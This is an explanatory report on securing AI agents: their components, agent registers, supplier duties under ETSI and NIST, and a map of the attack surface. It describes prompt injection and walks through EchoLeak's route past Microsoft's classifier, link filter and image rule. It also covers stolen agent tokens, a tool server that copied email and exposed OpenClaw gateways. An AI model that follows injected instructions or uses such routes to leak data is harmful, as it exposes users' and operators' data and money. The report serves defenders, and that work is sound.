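# Securing AI agents as networked software: attack surface, patching, retirement and the decision to deploy

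## What an AI agent is made of, and why it counts as networked software

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. The language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, only takes in text and produces more text. An agent adds ordinary software that turns some of that text into actions, such as sending a message or paying out money. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes the same two parts: at least one generative model, and "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. An assistant mainly answers a user's requests, and it becomes an agent to the extent that it can act through tools.

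Agents run on ordinary computers, hold passwords and keys, and exchange data with other services. They therefore need to be managed like a company's other software. Somebody has to know which agents exist, limit what they can reach, test and update them, deal with break-ins and eventually switch them off. Most of that work falls to the operator, the organisation that runs the agent in its own systems. The developer, which can be the same organisation, creates or adapts the model or the agent.

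### One email, start to finish

Take an online shop with a customer support agent that reads incoming email, looks up orders, writes to the customer database and issues refunds of up to $200. The shop's engineers wrote the agent's code, and the shop rents the model from an AI company. A customer writes that the $45 kettle from order 7316 arrived cracked and asks for a refund.

The email arrives in the support mailbox, where a program on the shop's server, called the harness, picks it up. The harness assembles the model's input, runs the tools and stores the agent's memory. For the kettle email, it gathers the shop's standing instructions (be polite, ask for an order number, refund damaged goods), a description of each tool, any notes from earlier exchanges with this customer, and the text of the email. It sends all of this over the internet to the AI company's servers, where the model runs.

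The model's first output is a short structured text that names the order lookup tool and the value 7316. The harness reads that text, runs the lookup, appends the result to the bundle and sends everything to the model again. The second output names the refund tool and the amount, $45. The third specifies an entry in the customer database. The fourth is a reply to the customer, which the harness sends from the support address. Last, the harness saves a note to memory that the customer has had one refund, and it will include that note when it sends the model her next email. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as the common design of the open-source agents it examines. The loop runs until the model signals that the task is complete or the harness reaches a maximum number of steps.

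Each of those services requires a credential, which is a key, token or password that proves the agent may use the service. The support agent has four credentials, one each for the mailbox, the order system, the customer database and the payment company. The harness attaches them to the tool calls, so they never need to be passed to the model. The $200 limit applies to the payment credential, and the payment company rejects any larger refund requested with that credential.

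The limit would have been much weaker if the shop had instead written "never refund more than $200" into the standing instructions. Pirch and colleagues point out that such text only guides the model, and that text later in the input can override it.

The parts run in different places, and different people keep them up to date.

| Component | Where it runs | What it connects to | Who updates it |
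|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The shop's server | The model, the memory and every tool | The shop's engineers; outside maintainers for the libraries inside it |
| Model | The AI company's data centre | The harness | The AI company |
| Order and database tools | The shop's server | The order system and customer database | The shop's engineers |
| Refund tool | A tool server at the payment company | The payment system | The payment company |
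| Mailbox | An email provider | Anyone who can send email | The email provider |
| Memory | Files on the shop's server | The harness | The agent, at every run |

A tool server is a program that offers tools to agents over a standard interface, most often the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The model's row would be different at a company that hosts a model on its own machines, because the company would have to replace the model itself. Memory differs from the other components because its contents come partly from customers' emails, and Pirch and colleagues warn that planted text can persist there and influence later runs.

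### The argument for existing security frameworks

Almost everything in that table would be familiar to a company's IT department. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies conclude that "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems". The partners are the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency (NSA), and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NSA (2026) announced the guidance on 30 April.

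The agencies give three reasons for managing AI risks and other IT risks within one framework. AI systems run on software and hardware, operate over networks and interact with other digital services, so they face many of the same threats as other IT. As organisations build AI into their everyday processes, AI risks also become harder to separate from other risks. Finally, a single framework lets an organisation apply principles it already trusts, such as layered defences, access control, continuous monitoring and rehearsed incident response. The agencies think this matters more for agents than for other AI, because autonomy and complexity can amplify conventional risks.

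This claim is about where the work of securing agents belongs, and the same agencies acknowledge that agents pose new problems. They write that agents are harder to secure than traditional digital systems and that controls designed for human staff do not always work for agents. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks.

Most specialists who have spoken publicly seem to agree. In January 2026, NIST asked for views on the agent risks that come from the model, as distinct from those that agents share with other software, such as flaws in login mechanisms. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that established cybersecurity principles remain relevant but need adapting. This is informed opinion, but it deserves limited weight because the respondents chose to reply. One adaptation concerns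 what counts as a security incident. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing US government definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. If a fraudster persuades the support agent to issue a refund, nobody has broken in, because the key was valid and the agent had permission to use it.

### Where the comparison holds

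Known flaws in agent software are a better test than opinion of whether an agent counts as networked software. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use. Suppose the library that the harness uses to open email attachments has a bug that lets a specially built file run commands on the shop's server. A patch is a change that removes the vulnerability. In this case, the library's maintainers would correct the code and the shop would install the new version. A mitigation makes the vulnerability harder to exploit or less harmful without removing it. For example, the shop might set the harness to discard all attachments until the patch arrives.

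Most publicly recorded flaws are of this ordinary kind. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, collected 295 security advisories that mention language-model components, published on the code-hosting site GitHub between January 2025 and January 2026. They found no new class of coding weakness. The most common weaknesses were code injection (24 cases), command injection (22) and unsafe deserialisation (22), in which a program rebuilds stored data so carelessly that a crafted file can run code. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, examined 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components to see how many require the attack to pass through the model. Five researchers checked the records by hand and found 41, or 1.4%.

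However, about half of those 41 (51.2%) were rated "critical", the highest severity, a much larger share than among ordinary flaws. Shifat and colleagues also read 100 of their advisories to identify the route an attacker would take. Forty-four involved the supply chain of outside components, 20 involved an agent with excessive permissions, and 18 involved manipulation of the model through its input. Many advisories fell into more than one category. The standard advisory format has no field for recording these routes.

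Both studies probably understate the model's role, because vulnerability databases list defects in published code. When an attacker persuades one company's agent to misbehave, there is often no defective package to report.

Outside components and network connections also behave as they do in other software. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a hypothetical case similar to the shop's. An organisation adds a third-party scheduling component to its support-ticket agent without properly reviewing the component's permissions. An attacker compromises the component, exploits access decisions that the system made at start-up and never rechecked, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The attacker uses techniques that are decades old and never has to deceive a language model.

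The same goes for credentials. Under the rule of least privilege, each component gets only the access its job requires, so the support agent's payment key can issue refunds but cannot, for example, change the bank account that receives the shop's takings. An agent's blast radius is everything an attacker could read, change or send after compromising it. For the support agent, that means the whole support mailbox, every customer record its database key can open, email in the shop's name, and repeated refunds of $200, since the cap applies to each refund and not to the day's total. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants organisations to count every key, delegated login and open session as part of the blast radius.

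Pirch and colleagues take the comparison furthest, treating the model as an untrusted user of a computer, the harness as the operating system's core and the tools as the functions that the core lets users call. On this view, the harness should enforce its rules whatever the model outputs, just as an operating system protects its files from a user who has fallen for a scam. None of the four agents they examined kept trusted and untrusted data apart in the model's input. They conclude that established operating-system techniques could mitigate many of the weaknesses, but that some of what agents do remains insecure by design. They chose to study the most open and extensible kind of agent, so a narrower one like the shop's should be somewhat more secure.

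### No firm boundary between instructions and data

The comparison is weakest at the model's input, and an older attack, SQL injection, helps explain why. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to databases. Suppose the shop's website has a search box for order numbers, and a careless programmer builds the database command by pasting in whatever the visitor types. An attacker types a number followed by a second command that asks for every customer's address. The database receives one string of text and executes both commands. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately, as a value, so the database never treats that text as a command.

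Prompt injection looks similar. The attacker places text in material the model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* gives the example of a data lookup agent that an attacker tricks into sending raw customer records instead of a summary. The support agent is open to the same attack because anyone can email it.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the NCSC, explains how the two attacks differ. A database engine handles commands and values differently, so engineers can enforce the separation between them. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. It receives the shop's instructions and the customer's email as one sequence, with no separate blank for the email to fill. Engineers can mark the email as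 data, scan it for suspicious phrases or train the model to give priority to instructions. David C argues that these measures all impose a distinction that the technology itself does not make, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can repair this flaw in conventional software, but with a model they can only make the trick less likely and limit what it achieves. A system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may therefore be a poor use for a language model, David C adds. David C also passes on a rule of thumb that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing. The support agent breaks this rule by design because it reads email from strangers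 and can pay out money.

David C hedges this argument ("very possible", "a good chance"), and it rests on how today's models work, so a different architecture could overturn it. But OpenAI has conceded the main point despite its commercial interest in disagreeing. Fortune (2025) quoted the company as writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Better training does help, and in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. But it also reproduces a 2025 attack email, written as a dull follow-up about restructuring paperwork, that worked in half of the test runs. OpenAI says filters usually miss such messages because spotting them is as hard as spotting a lie. It compares the agent to a human support worker who can grant refunds. The employer expects customers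 to mislead the worker occasionally and uses fixed systems to cap the loss.

### Different responses to the same input

An agent can take different actions when given the same prompt. ASD's ACSC and its partners give three causes: randomness in how the model produces text, differences in the rest of its input, and changes in the systems around it. The agent might answer the kettle email with a refund on Monday and a request for a photograph on Tuesday. Pirch and colleagues found the same variability in skills, the written guides that tell some agents how to carry out a task. A skill describes a procedure, but the model chooses the tool calls each time.

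Ordinary software also has intermittent faults, so the difference is partly one of degree. But engineers normally treat such a fault as a bug to track down, whereas variation is part of an agent's design. One successful test is therefore weaker evidence for an agent than for a payroll program, and investigators may fail to reproduce an incident even if they have the original email.

### Behaviour that nobody can correct by editing a line

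If the shop's website charges the wrong postage, an engineer can find the faulty line and change it. An engineer can't do the same for a model that grants refunds too readily when customers tell hard-luck stories, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set in training, and no small group of them holds the refund policy. The shop can reword its instructions, though the model may not always follow them. It can wait for the AI company to train a new version, which may behave differently in other ways too. Or it can tighten the ordinary code and the limits around the model. In its January request, NIST asked how updating an agent differs from updating traditional software and other AI.

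Some flaws that involve the model can be properly patched because the defect is in code that uses the model's output without enough checks. Ma and colleagues cite a case in Langroid, an open-source framework for building agents, where an attacker could induce the model to write a malicious expression that the framework then executed. Engineers can fix this in the framework without changing the model. But these flaws seem harder to repair than most. When Ma and colleagues tested 20 combinations of automated repair tool and model, the first-attempt success rate was on average 10.8% lower than for other vulnerabilities, and 16 of the 20 combinations repaired nothing in at least one category.

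An update fixes the bug in the shop's attachment library. The model can still be tricked, so the shop keeps using it with the $200 cap in place, and its replacement will need the cap too.

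## Listing every agent and deciding who maintains it

The $200 cap stays in place only if somebody at the shop knows the agent exists and is responsible for maintaining it. An agent register lists all of an operator's agents, with each one's owner, purpose, components, permissions and retirement date. Companies have kept similar lists of laptops and servers for decades. Agents are harder to track because an employee with a work login and a free account can set one up in an afternoon without asking the IT department.

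*Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) uses the term "agent sprawl" for a situation in which departments set up agents that duplicate one another, nobody is clearly accountable for them, and they keep their permissions after the task that justified them has ended.

### Where to look for agents

No single record covers every agent, so the shop has to search several. A good place to start is its identity provider, the service that checks employees' logins. The provider usually keeps one list of the outside apps that employees have connected to their work accounts and another of service accounts, which are logins for programs. If a warehouse manager has connected a scheduling agent to her mailbox, the first list should show the app and its permissions.

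This search will miss an agent that logs in with an employee's own password. According to NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*, people commonly give agents their personal and work credentials. The shop's records then attribute everything the agent does to the employee.

Network logs fill part of that gap. They record which of the shop's machines connect to AI companies' servers, and when. Hundreds of requests at 3 a.m. from a computer in an empty office suggest an agent. But beyond that, the logs usually show only the volume of traffic, so someone has to check further to tell an agent from an assistant. The logs also miss agents that run entirely in a supplier's cloud. Expense claims and card statements are better for finding those, but they don't show free services.

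Browser extensions need a separate check. An AI extension can read the page an employee has open and press buttons on it using the employee's logged-in session, so its actions in the order system look like the employee's own. If the shop manages its browsers centrally, it can list the extensions on each one.

Developers' machines are probably the hardest to search. Programmers often run agents locally, and NIST notes that this makes it difficult to maintain a central record of agent identities. The shop can still look for configuration files that list an agent's tool servers, and for stored keys, which people often leave unprotected in those files and in logs.

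The shop should also check the software it already pays for, because a supplier can add an agent to a helpdesk or accounting product in a routine update. And it should ask its staff, who may know about tools these searches would miss.

### What to record

Prakash and colleagues point out that there is no standard set of fields. The question was still open when the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example security designs with industry, asked for comments in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). One of its questions was which information is essential to an agent's identity.

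The registry that Prakash and colleagues propose records who is accountable for an agent, what it can do, which credentials identify it and what work it may take on. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, also requires organisations to list the connections between their assets. An entry that follows both might look like this for the support agent:

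| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of customer support; the lead engineer is deputy |
| Purpose | Answer emails about orders and refund damaged goods |
| Components | Harness and its libraries; rented model, with its exact version; order and database tools; payment company's tool server; mailbox; memory files |
| Credentials | Four, used by no other program or person: mailbox, order system, customer database, payment company. Storage place and expiry date for each |
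| Permissions | Read and send support email; read orders; read and write customer records; issue refunds of up to $200 each, with no daily limit |
| Who can feed it text | Anyone who can send email; the payment company, through its tool descriptions and results |
| Stored data | Notes on past customers, on the shop's server |
| Suppliers | AI company, payment company and email provider, with a security contact at each |
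| How to stop it | Shut down the harness, then revoke all four credentials |
| Last test and last register check | 12 November 2026; 1 December 2026 |
| Retirement date | 31 December 2027, unless the owner renews it |

Filling in the form can expose problems. Here the permissions row shows that nobody has set a daily limit on refunds, so the owner now has to set one or accept the risk. The retirement date can also expose an agent that nobody cares enough about to renew, and that agent should lose its access to the customer database.

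Each agent should be assigned to a job title as well as a named person. If the head of support is responsible for an agent and leaves, the next head of support takes it over. Otherwise, the agent could run for years under the name of somebody who has left.

### Checking the register against what is running

A register lists the agents that people believe are running. The shop can check it against credentials, because an agent needs a credential to act on another system. The payment company can supply a list of every live key on the shop's account, with the date each was last used. Suppose the list has five keys. One is the support agent's, which is in the register, and the finance team recognises three others that belong to the website and the accounting software. Nobody recognises the fifth, which was used to issue 40 refunds last month.

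The shop should find out who created that key and what program uses it. If it can't tell from the records, it can reduce the key's permissions, then disable it at a quiet hour and see what stops working. It should do the same for the order system, the customer database and the mailbox.

The register may also list an agent that stopped running months ago but whose key still works. NIST warns that other agents can find such orphaned credentials and use them to gain access that nobody meant to give them. An entry can also be wrong about an agent that is still running, for instance because an engineer widened the database key's permissions during an outage and never narrowed them. The shop should therefore copy permissions into the register from the live systems, not from the original design.

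None of this works if agents share logins with people. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that runs it. If the support agent used the lead engineer's login, the shop could not tell the agent's database queries from the engineer's, or revoke access for one without locking out the other.

There is little evidence on how much this reduces harm. Prakash and colleagues simulated small, medium and large healthcare organisations over six months, with and without a scheme that combines a registry with enforced permissions, logging and planned retirement. In the simulation, the scheme cut incidents by 56–63% compared with no governance, and about 80% of the benefit disappeared when adoption stalled. But the researchers assumed how likely each event was and how often staff would detect it, so these results depend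 on their assumptions and were not measured in real hospitals. The results are also for the whole scheme, which does much more than keep a list. The result about stalled adoption is at least plausible, since an out-of-date register may give false confidence.

### Shadow AI, and whether to ban it

Shadow AI is the use of AI tools inside an organisation without its approval or knowledge. People can do this without meaning to break a rule. The warehouse manager may have connected the scheduling agent to her mailbox because it saves her an hour a day. NIST attributes many insecure deployments to pressure to show results quickly, and notes that a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get a prototype working.

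Organizations also lose track of agents they have approved. A team gets permission to use an assistant for drafting replies, and a later update lets the assistant write to the customer database. It is now an agent, but the register still lists it as a writing aid. Or a trial ends, the engineer running it moves to another project, and the program keeps running.

There is a good case for a ban. An agent that uses an employee's login can reach everything the employee can. If the shop does not know about the agent, the shop cannot update it, monitor it or shut it down after a break-in, and has no idea what the supplier does with customers' data. The shop can also enforce part of a ban with software. Many identity providers can block new connections to outside apps until an administrator approves them, and centrally managed browsers can refuse extensions that are not on an approved list.

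However, a company can enforce little outside its own systems. None of the searches above will find an employee who forwards customers' emails to a personal account and runs an agent there. A strict ban may make this more likely, and it gives people who already use such tools a reason to keep quiet. NIST expects people to go on sharing credentials with agents unless the "secure path" is also the "easy path". This is only a forecast, and it concerns consumers, over whom companies have much less control than over staff. Still, a ban does nothing about the warehouse manager's motive, which is convenience.

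Approved alternatives have drawbacks too. Somebody has to review and pay for them, and a badly configured agent that the company gives to everyone can do more damage than one employee's experiment. Some staff will still prefer a tool that is not on the list.

The best policy is probably a narrow ban with a quick way to get approval. The shop could forbid any unregistered agent from holding a credential for customer data or payments, offer an approved tool for ordinary office work, and promise to answer new requests within a few days. It could also let employees declare existing agents without penalty. ETSI similarly advises organisations to encourage staff to report security risks in AI systems.

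### Who does what under ETSI EN 304 223

Even with a complete register, someone must still decide which organisation maintains each component. ETSI's standard EN 304 223, adopted in December 2025, assigns duties by role. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) traces the standard to work by the UK's NCSC and Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The standard contains 13 principles across five stages of a system's life.

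The standard defines five roles: developers, operators (which it calls "system operators"), data custodians, end-users and "affected entities". Data custodians keep the data accurate and control who may use it. Affected entities are people and technologies that the system affects only indirectly. They and end-users have almost no duties. In the table, "must" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

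| Stage | Duty | Developer | System operator | Data custodian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Assess need and risks | Must do so, alone or with the operator | Must do so, alone or with the developer | Joins in if part of the developer's organisation |
| Development | Inventory | Must list its assets and their connections | Must list its assets and their connections | Must list its assets and their connections |
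| Development | Test | Must test before release | Must test before deployment, with the developer's support | None |
| Deployment | Inform users | Must give the operator the information it needs | Must explain data use and the system's limits | None |
| Maintenance | Update | Must supply patches where possible and notify operators | Must deliver them to users | None |
| Maintenance | Monitor | Should track performance over time | Must log actions; should analyse the logs | None |
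| End of life | Dispose | Must securely delete data and settings | Must securely delete data and settings | Takes part |

One organisation can hold several roles. The shop built the support agent around a rented model, runs it and controls the customer data, so it is a developer, a system operator and a data custodian. The AI company developed the model, so both are developers and both have to test. The AI company tests the model in general, but only the shop can test how it behaves with the shop's refund tool and customers' emails.

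The ETSI standard covers AI systems in general and has no separate provisions for agents. ETSI intends it to support the cybersecurity provisions of the EU's AI Act, and welcomes its use outside Europe. Companies can also make it binding by writing it into their contracts with each other.

### When four suppliers share one agent

Suppose a rival retailer assembles a similar agent from parts. It rents the model from an AI company, the harness from a software vendor, the refund tool server from a payment company and the machine that runs the agent from a hosting company.

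One evening the payment company adds a function to its tool server that sends a refund to a new bank account. The harness fetches the list of available functions each time it starts, and the retailer's existing key works for the new one, so by morning the agent can use it. A fraudster writes in, claims that the old account is closed, and gets the money. The model had passed the AI company's tests, the harness had passed the vendor's, and the new function worked as the payment company designed it, but nobody had tested the three together.

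ETSI requires operators to reassess threats when a new setting or option appears, but the retailer could not do that without knowing about the change. The payment company arguably has no role under the standard, since it neither builds nor runs an AI system. The standard affects such companies only through their customers. The retailer must assess the risks of outside components and investigate external providers before working with them, and it should make sure those providers follow the standard.

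Investigating the fraud would be difficult too. The records may be spread across four suppliers, with the text sent to the model at the AI company, the tool calls at the harness vendor, the transfers at the payment company and the network connections at the hosting company. If one supplier deletes its records after a week, or if the four sets of records share no reference number, the retailer may never work out what happened. ETSI makes the operator responsible for logging, but an operator can only log what its suppliers let it see.

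If the cause is prompt injection, the retailer may also have no supplier to blame. ETSI requires developers to warn operators about threats that the developers cannot resolve. The warning helps the retailer plan, but the retailer still bears the risk.

Officials have not settled these questions either. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibilities among model developers, deployers and users as future work.

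Until then, contracts have to fill the gaps. The most useful terms differ by supplier.

| Supplier | What the contract should settle |
|---|---|
| AI company | Notice before a model version changes or disappears; how long the company keeps the retailer's data, and whether it trains on it |
| Harness vendor | A list of the libraries inside; deadlines for fixing serious flaws; access to tool-call logs |
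| Payment company | Notice of new or changed functions, which stay off until the retailer accepts them; refund limits on the payment company's side |
| Hosting company | Who patches the operating system; who can log in to the machine; how long logs and backups survive |

All four contracts should also set a deadline for reporting incidents, require the supplier to preserve evidence, and state who bears a loss when every component worked as designed. The last term will probably be the hardest to agree on.

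A small retailer may have to accept a large supplier's standard terms. ETSI requires operators that choose poorly documented or poorly secured components to be able to justify the choice in writing and to add controls of their own. The retailer could note in its register that the payment company gives no notice of changes, and set the harness to accept only functions on a fixed list. The agent would then have been unable to use the new bank-account function.

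### What NIST has published on agents

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes three lines of work: voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards, support for open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agent identity and security testing.

So far the initiative has mostly gathered opinions. NIST has published its analysis of the replies to its January request on agent security. NCCoE's February concept paper on identity, which proposed a project, drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference session description. NCCoE has since released a summary of the comments and opened an online hub for its material. It has also begun a blog series, which includes the August post on common mistakes and an October post, *Design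 Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

The identity project is at an early stage. On its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NCCoE is still asking for feedback on the project's scope and on whether a working demonstration would be the best result, and it has yet to publish a draft project description. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term NIST now uses for AI, so anyone searching its website will need both terms.

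Some related NIST work is further along. In September 2026, NIST finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens, the digital passes that let a program use a service without a password. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

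Other documents are drafts or plans. NIST is taking comments until 18 December 2026 on a draft classification of attacks on agents and the defences against them. It has also proposed "overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. NIST says organisations may use as many or as few of these suggestions as apply to them.

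NIST's frameworks are voluntary, but the law firm Pillsbury notes that they often influence what regulators expect and what large buyers demand, especially in finance. The shop's payment company may therefore ask for some of these practices before any law requires them.

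## Mapping the attack surface, with a real breach for each way in

The register entry for the support agent records who can feed it text. An attack map starts with that entry and adds every other point where an outsider could put something into the agent or get something out. Together, these points are the agent's attack surface. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that every component of an agent widens its attack surface.

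*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) divides the attack surface into four layers: infrastructure, tools, the agent's behaviour and the model. It argues that each layer needs its own kind of check. An engineer can compare a server's version number with a list of known flaws, but no fixed rule can determine whether someone could talk an agent into misusing its tools. An operator will probably find it easier to examine one entry point at a time, starting with the mailbox.

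### Content the agent reads

Anyone who can get text into the model's input can attempt a prompt injection. The best-documented case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their email and files. Researchers at Aim Security found that a stranger could extract a company's internal data by sending one employee an email.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. The email looks like ordinary business correspondence, and nothing happens until the employee asks Copilot a question. Copilot then retrieves the email along with internal documents, and the email's instructions lead it to put sensitive details into the web address of an image in its answer. When the employee's software automatically tries to load the image, the request sends those details to the attacker. The employee doesn't click anything and may see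 only a broken image.

Microsoft had three defences against this: a classifier that looked for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a browser rule that limited where images could come from. The researchers got past all three. They got around the browser rule by using a Microsoft service that the rule allowed to fetch the attacker's address.

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June, and customers had nothing to install. More than 10,000 businesses had connected Copilot to their systems by mid-2024, so the exposure was wide. But Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used the flaw against customers, and the US agency CISA lists exploitation as "none" in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026),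 Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a related demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when connected to a user's Gmail. The stolen data left from the AI service's own servers, so the victim's employer might have found no trace of the theft in its network logs.

The equivalent entry point in the support agent is the mailbox, and the attack would be simpler. Copilot could not send email, so the researchers needed the image, but the support agent replies to strangers all day. If an email got it to look up another customer and include her address in the reply, it would be using only its normal functions. Outsiders' text also arrives by less obvious routes, such as the delivery note a customer types at checkout, which the model processes whenever it looks up the order.

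### Stored credentials

A thief who has an agent's credentials can use its access without going through the agent. Drift is a website chatbot owned by the sales software company Salesloft. Many businesses that used it connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. Each connection relied on an access token, and Salesloft stored its customers' tokens in its own cloud account. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) points out that those customers had in effect extended their trust boundary into Salesloft's cloud, though most of them probably thought of Drift as just another approved Salesforce app.

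An intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, according to The Record's *Salesloft*, and later reached Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues found that the intruder used them from 8 August until at least 18 August to export large volumes of data from companies' Salesforce accounts (*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, 2025). Larsen told The Record that Google knew of at least 700 victims. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce, and Salesloft later took Drift offline. Although Drift is an AI product, the published accounts describe no attempt to deceive its model.

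One victim, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published a timeline. The intruder logged in on 12 August, spent several days working out how much data there was and what limits applied to exports, and on 17 August copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare heard about the breach on 23 August.

Most of the stolen text was contact details and routine support questions. But customers sometimes paste passwords and keys into support messages, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the text. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse. Larsen and colleagues think such secrets were the main target, because the thief searched the stolen data for passwords and cloud keys that might give access to other systems. Another victim, the Canadian investment service Wealthsimple, said that the intruder had accessed customers' government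 IDs and Social Insurance numbers.

The support agent's four credentials are on the shop's server. A thief with the database key could copy every record it opens, much faster than by coaxing them out of the agent by email. A thief with the payment key would still be limited to $200 per refund, but could ignore the rule that refunds are only for damaged goods, because that rule exists only in the model's instructions. The support mailbox, like Cloudflare's support cases, contains whatever customers have sent over the years.

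### Tool servers and add-ons

In September 2025 someone altered a popular tool server to copy its users' email. The package, postmark-mcp, let agents send messages through the email delivery service Postmark. It was available on npm, a public library of code packages, but Postmark had nothing to do with it. The first 15 versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address.

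An agent with this version installed would have shown no sign of a problem. The model would call the tool to send an email, the email would arrive, and the tool would report success. The harness's log of tool calls would also look normal, because the copying happened inside the tool.

Nobody knows how many organisations lost email. Koi, the security company that discovered the extra line, counted about 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that a fifth of them were in active use, and arrived at about 300 organisations sending between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. Koi calls this a "guestimate", and it also sells protection against such packages. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives a total of about 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared. If that is right, Koi's weekly figure is close to the total. Automated systems also download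 packages, so the true number of victims may be well below 300. The exposure was also short, since ThaiCERT dates the bad version to 17 September and OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) publicly listed it as malicious on 26 September.

The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact. This stopped new installations, but installed copies kept forwarding email until their owners removed them. Those owners also had to replace any password or key that had passed through the tool.

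A tool can do harm through its description as well as its code. Yang and colleagues note that the model treats the description as trusted context, so a malicious description can steer the model. ASD's ACSC and its partners add that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. Skills, the written instructions that some agents follow, carry a similar risk. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, describes a test where researchers uploaded a skill with a hidden malicious prompt to a public registry. They also exploited flaws in the registry to make the skill look trustworthy, and its download count passed 4,000 within an hour. A high download count is therefore poor evidence that an add-on is safe.

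For the support agent, the nearest equivalent is the payment company's tool server. The shop at least has a contract with that company and knows whom to call. The greater danger is probably that an engineer in a hurry to replace the mailbox connection will search a public library for the email provider's name and install the first result.

### Exposed gateways and control panels

OpenClaw, formerly called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and talk to through messaging apps. Its gateway is the program that connects the user, the model and the tools. It should accept connections only from the machine it runs on, but *ASTELD* (2026) reports that configuration mistakes, cloud hosting and users' own choices frequently expose it to the public internet.

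In January 2026, according to MITRE, a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels that anyone could open. The panels exposed the credentials for connected applications. They also let the researcher give the agent orders through its chat window, which led to full control of the software container the agent ran in. An attacker with this access needs no hidden instructions, because the agent treats the attacker's orders as its owner's.

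Larger scans followed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 exposed copies at 28,663 internet addresses. Of these, 12,812 had flaws that would let an attacker run commands on the machine. *ASTELD* reports that about 500,000 copies were reachable from the internet in late March and more than 15,000 were directly exploitable. The two sets of figures may not be comparable, so they are weak evidence of whether the exploitable share fell. The total did grow. In SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, the company's head of threat research notes that exposure usually declines after a first scan as owners apply patches, but OpenClaw's rose because new users arrived so quickly.

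SecurityScorecard linked 549 of the exposed copies to earlier breach activity, but neither an open control panel nor such a link shows that anyone broke in through the agent.

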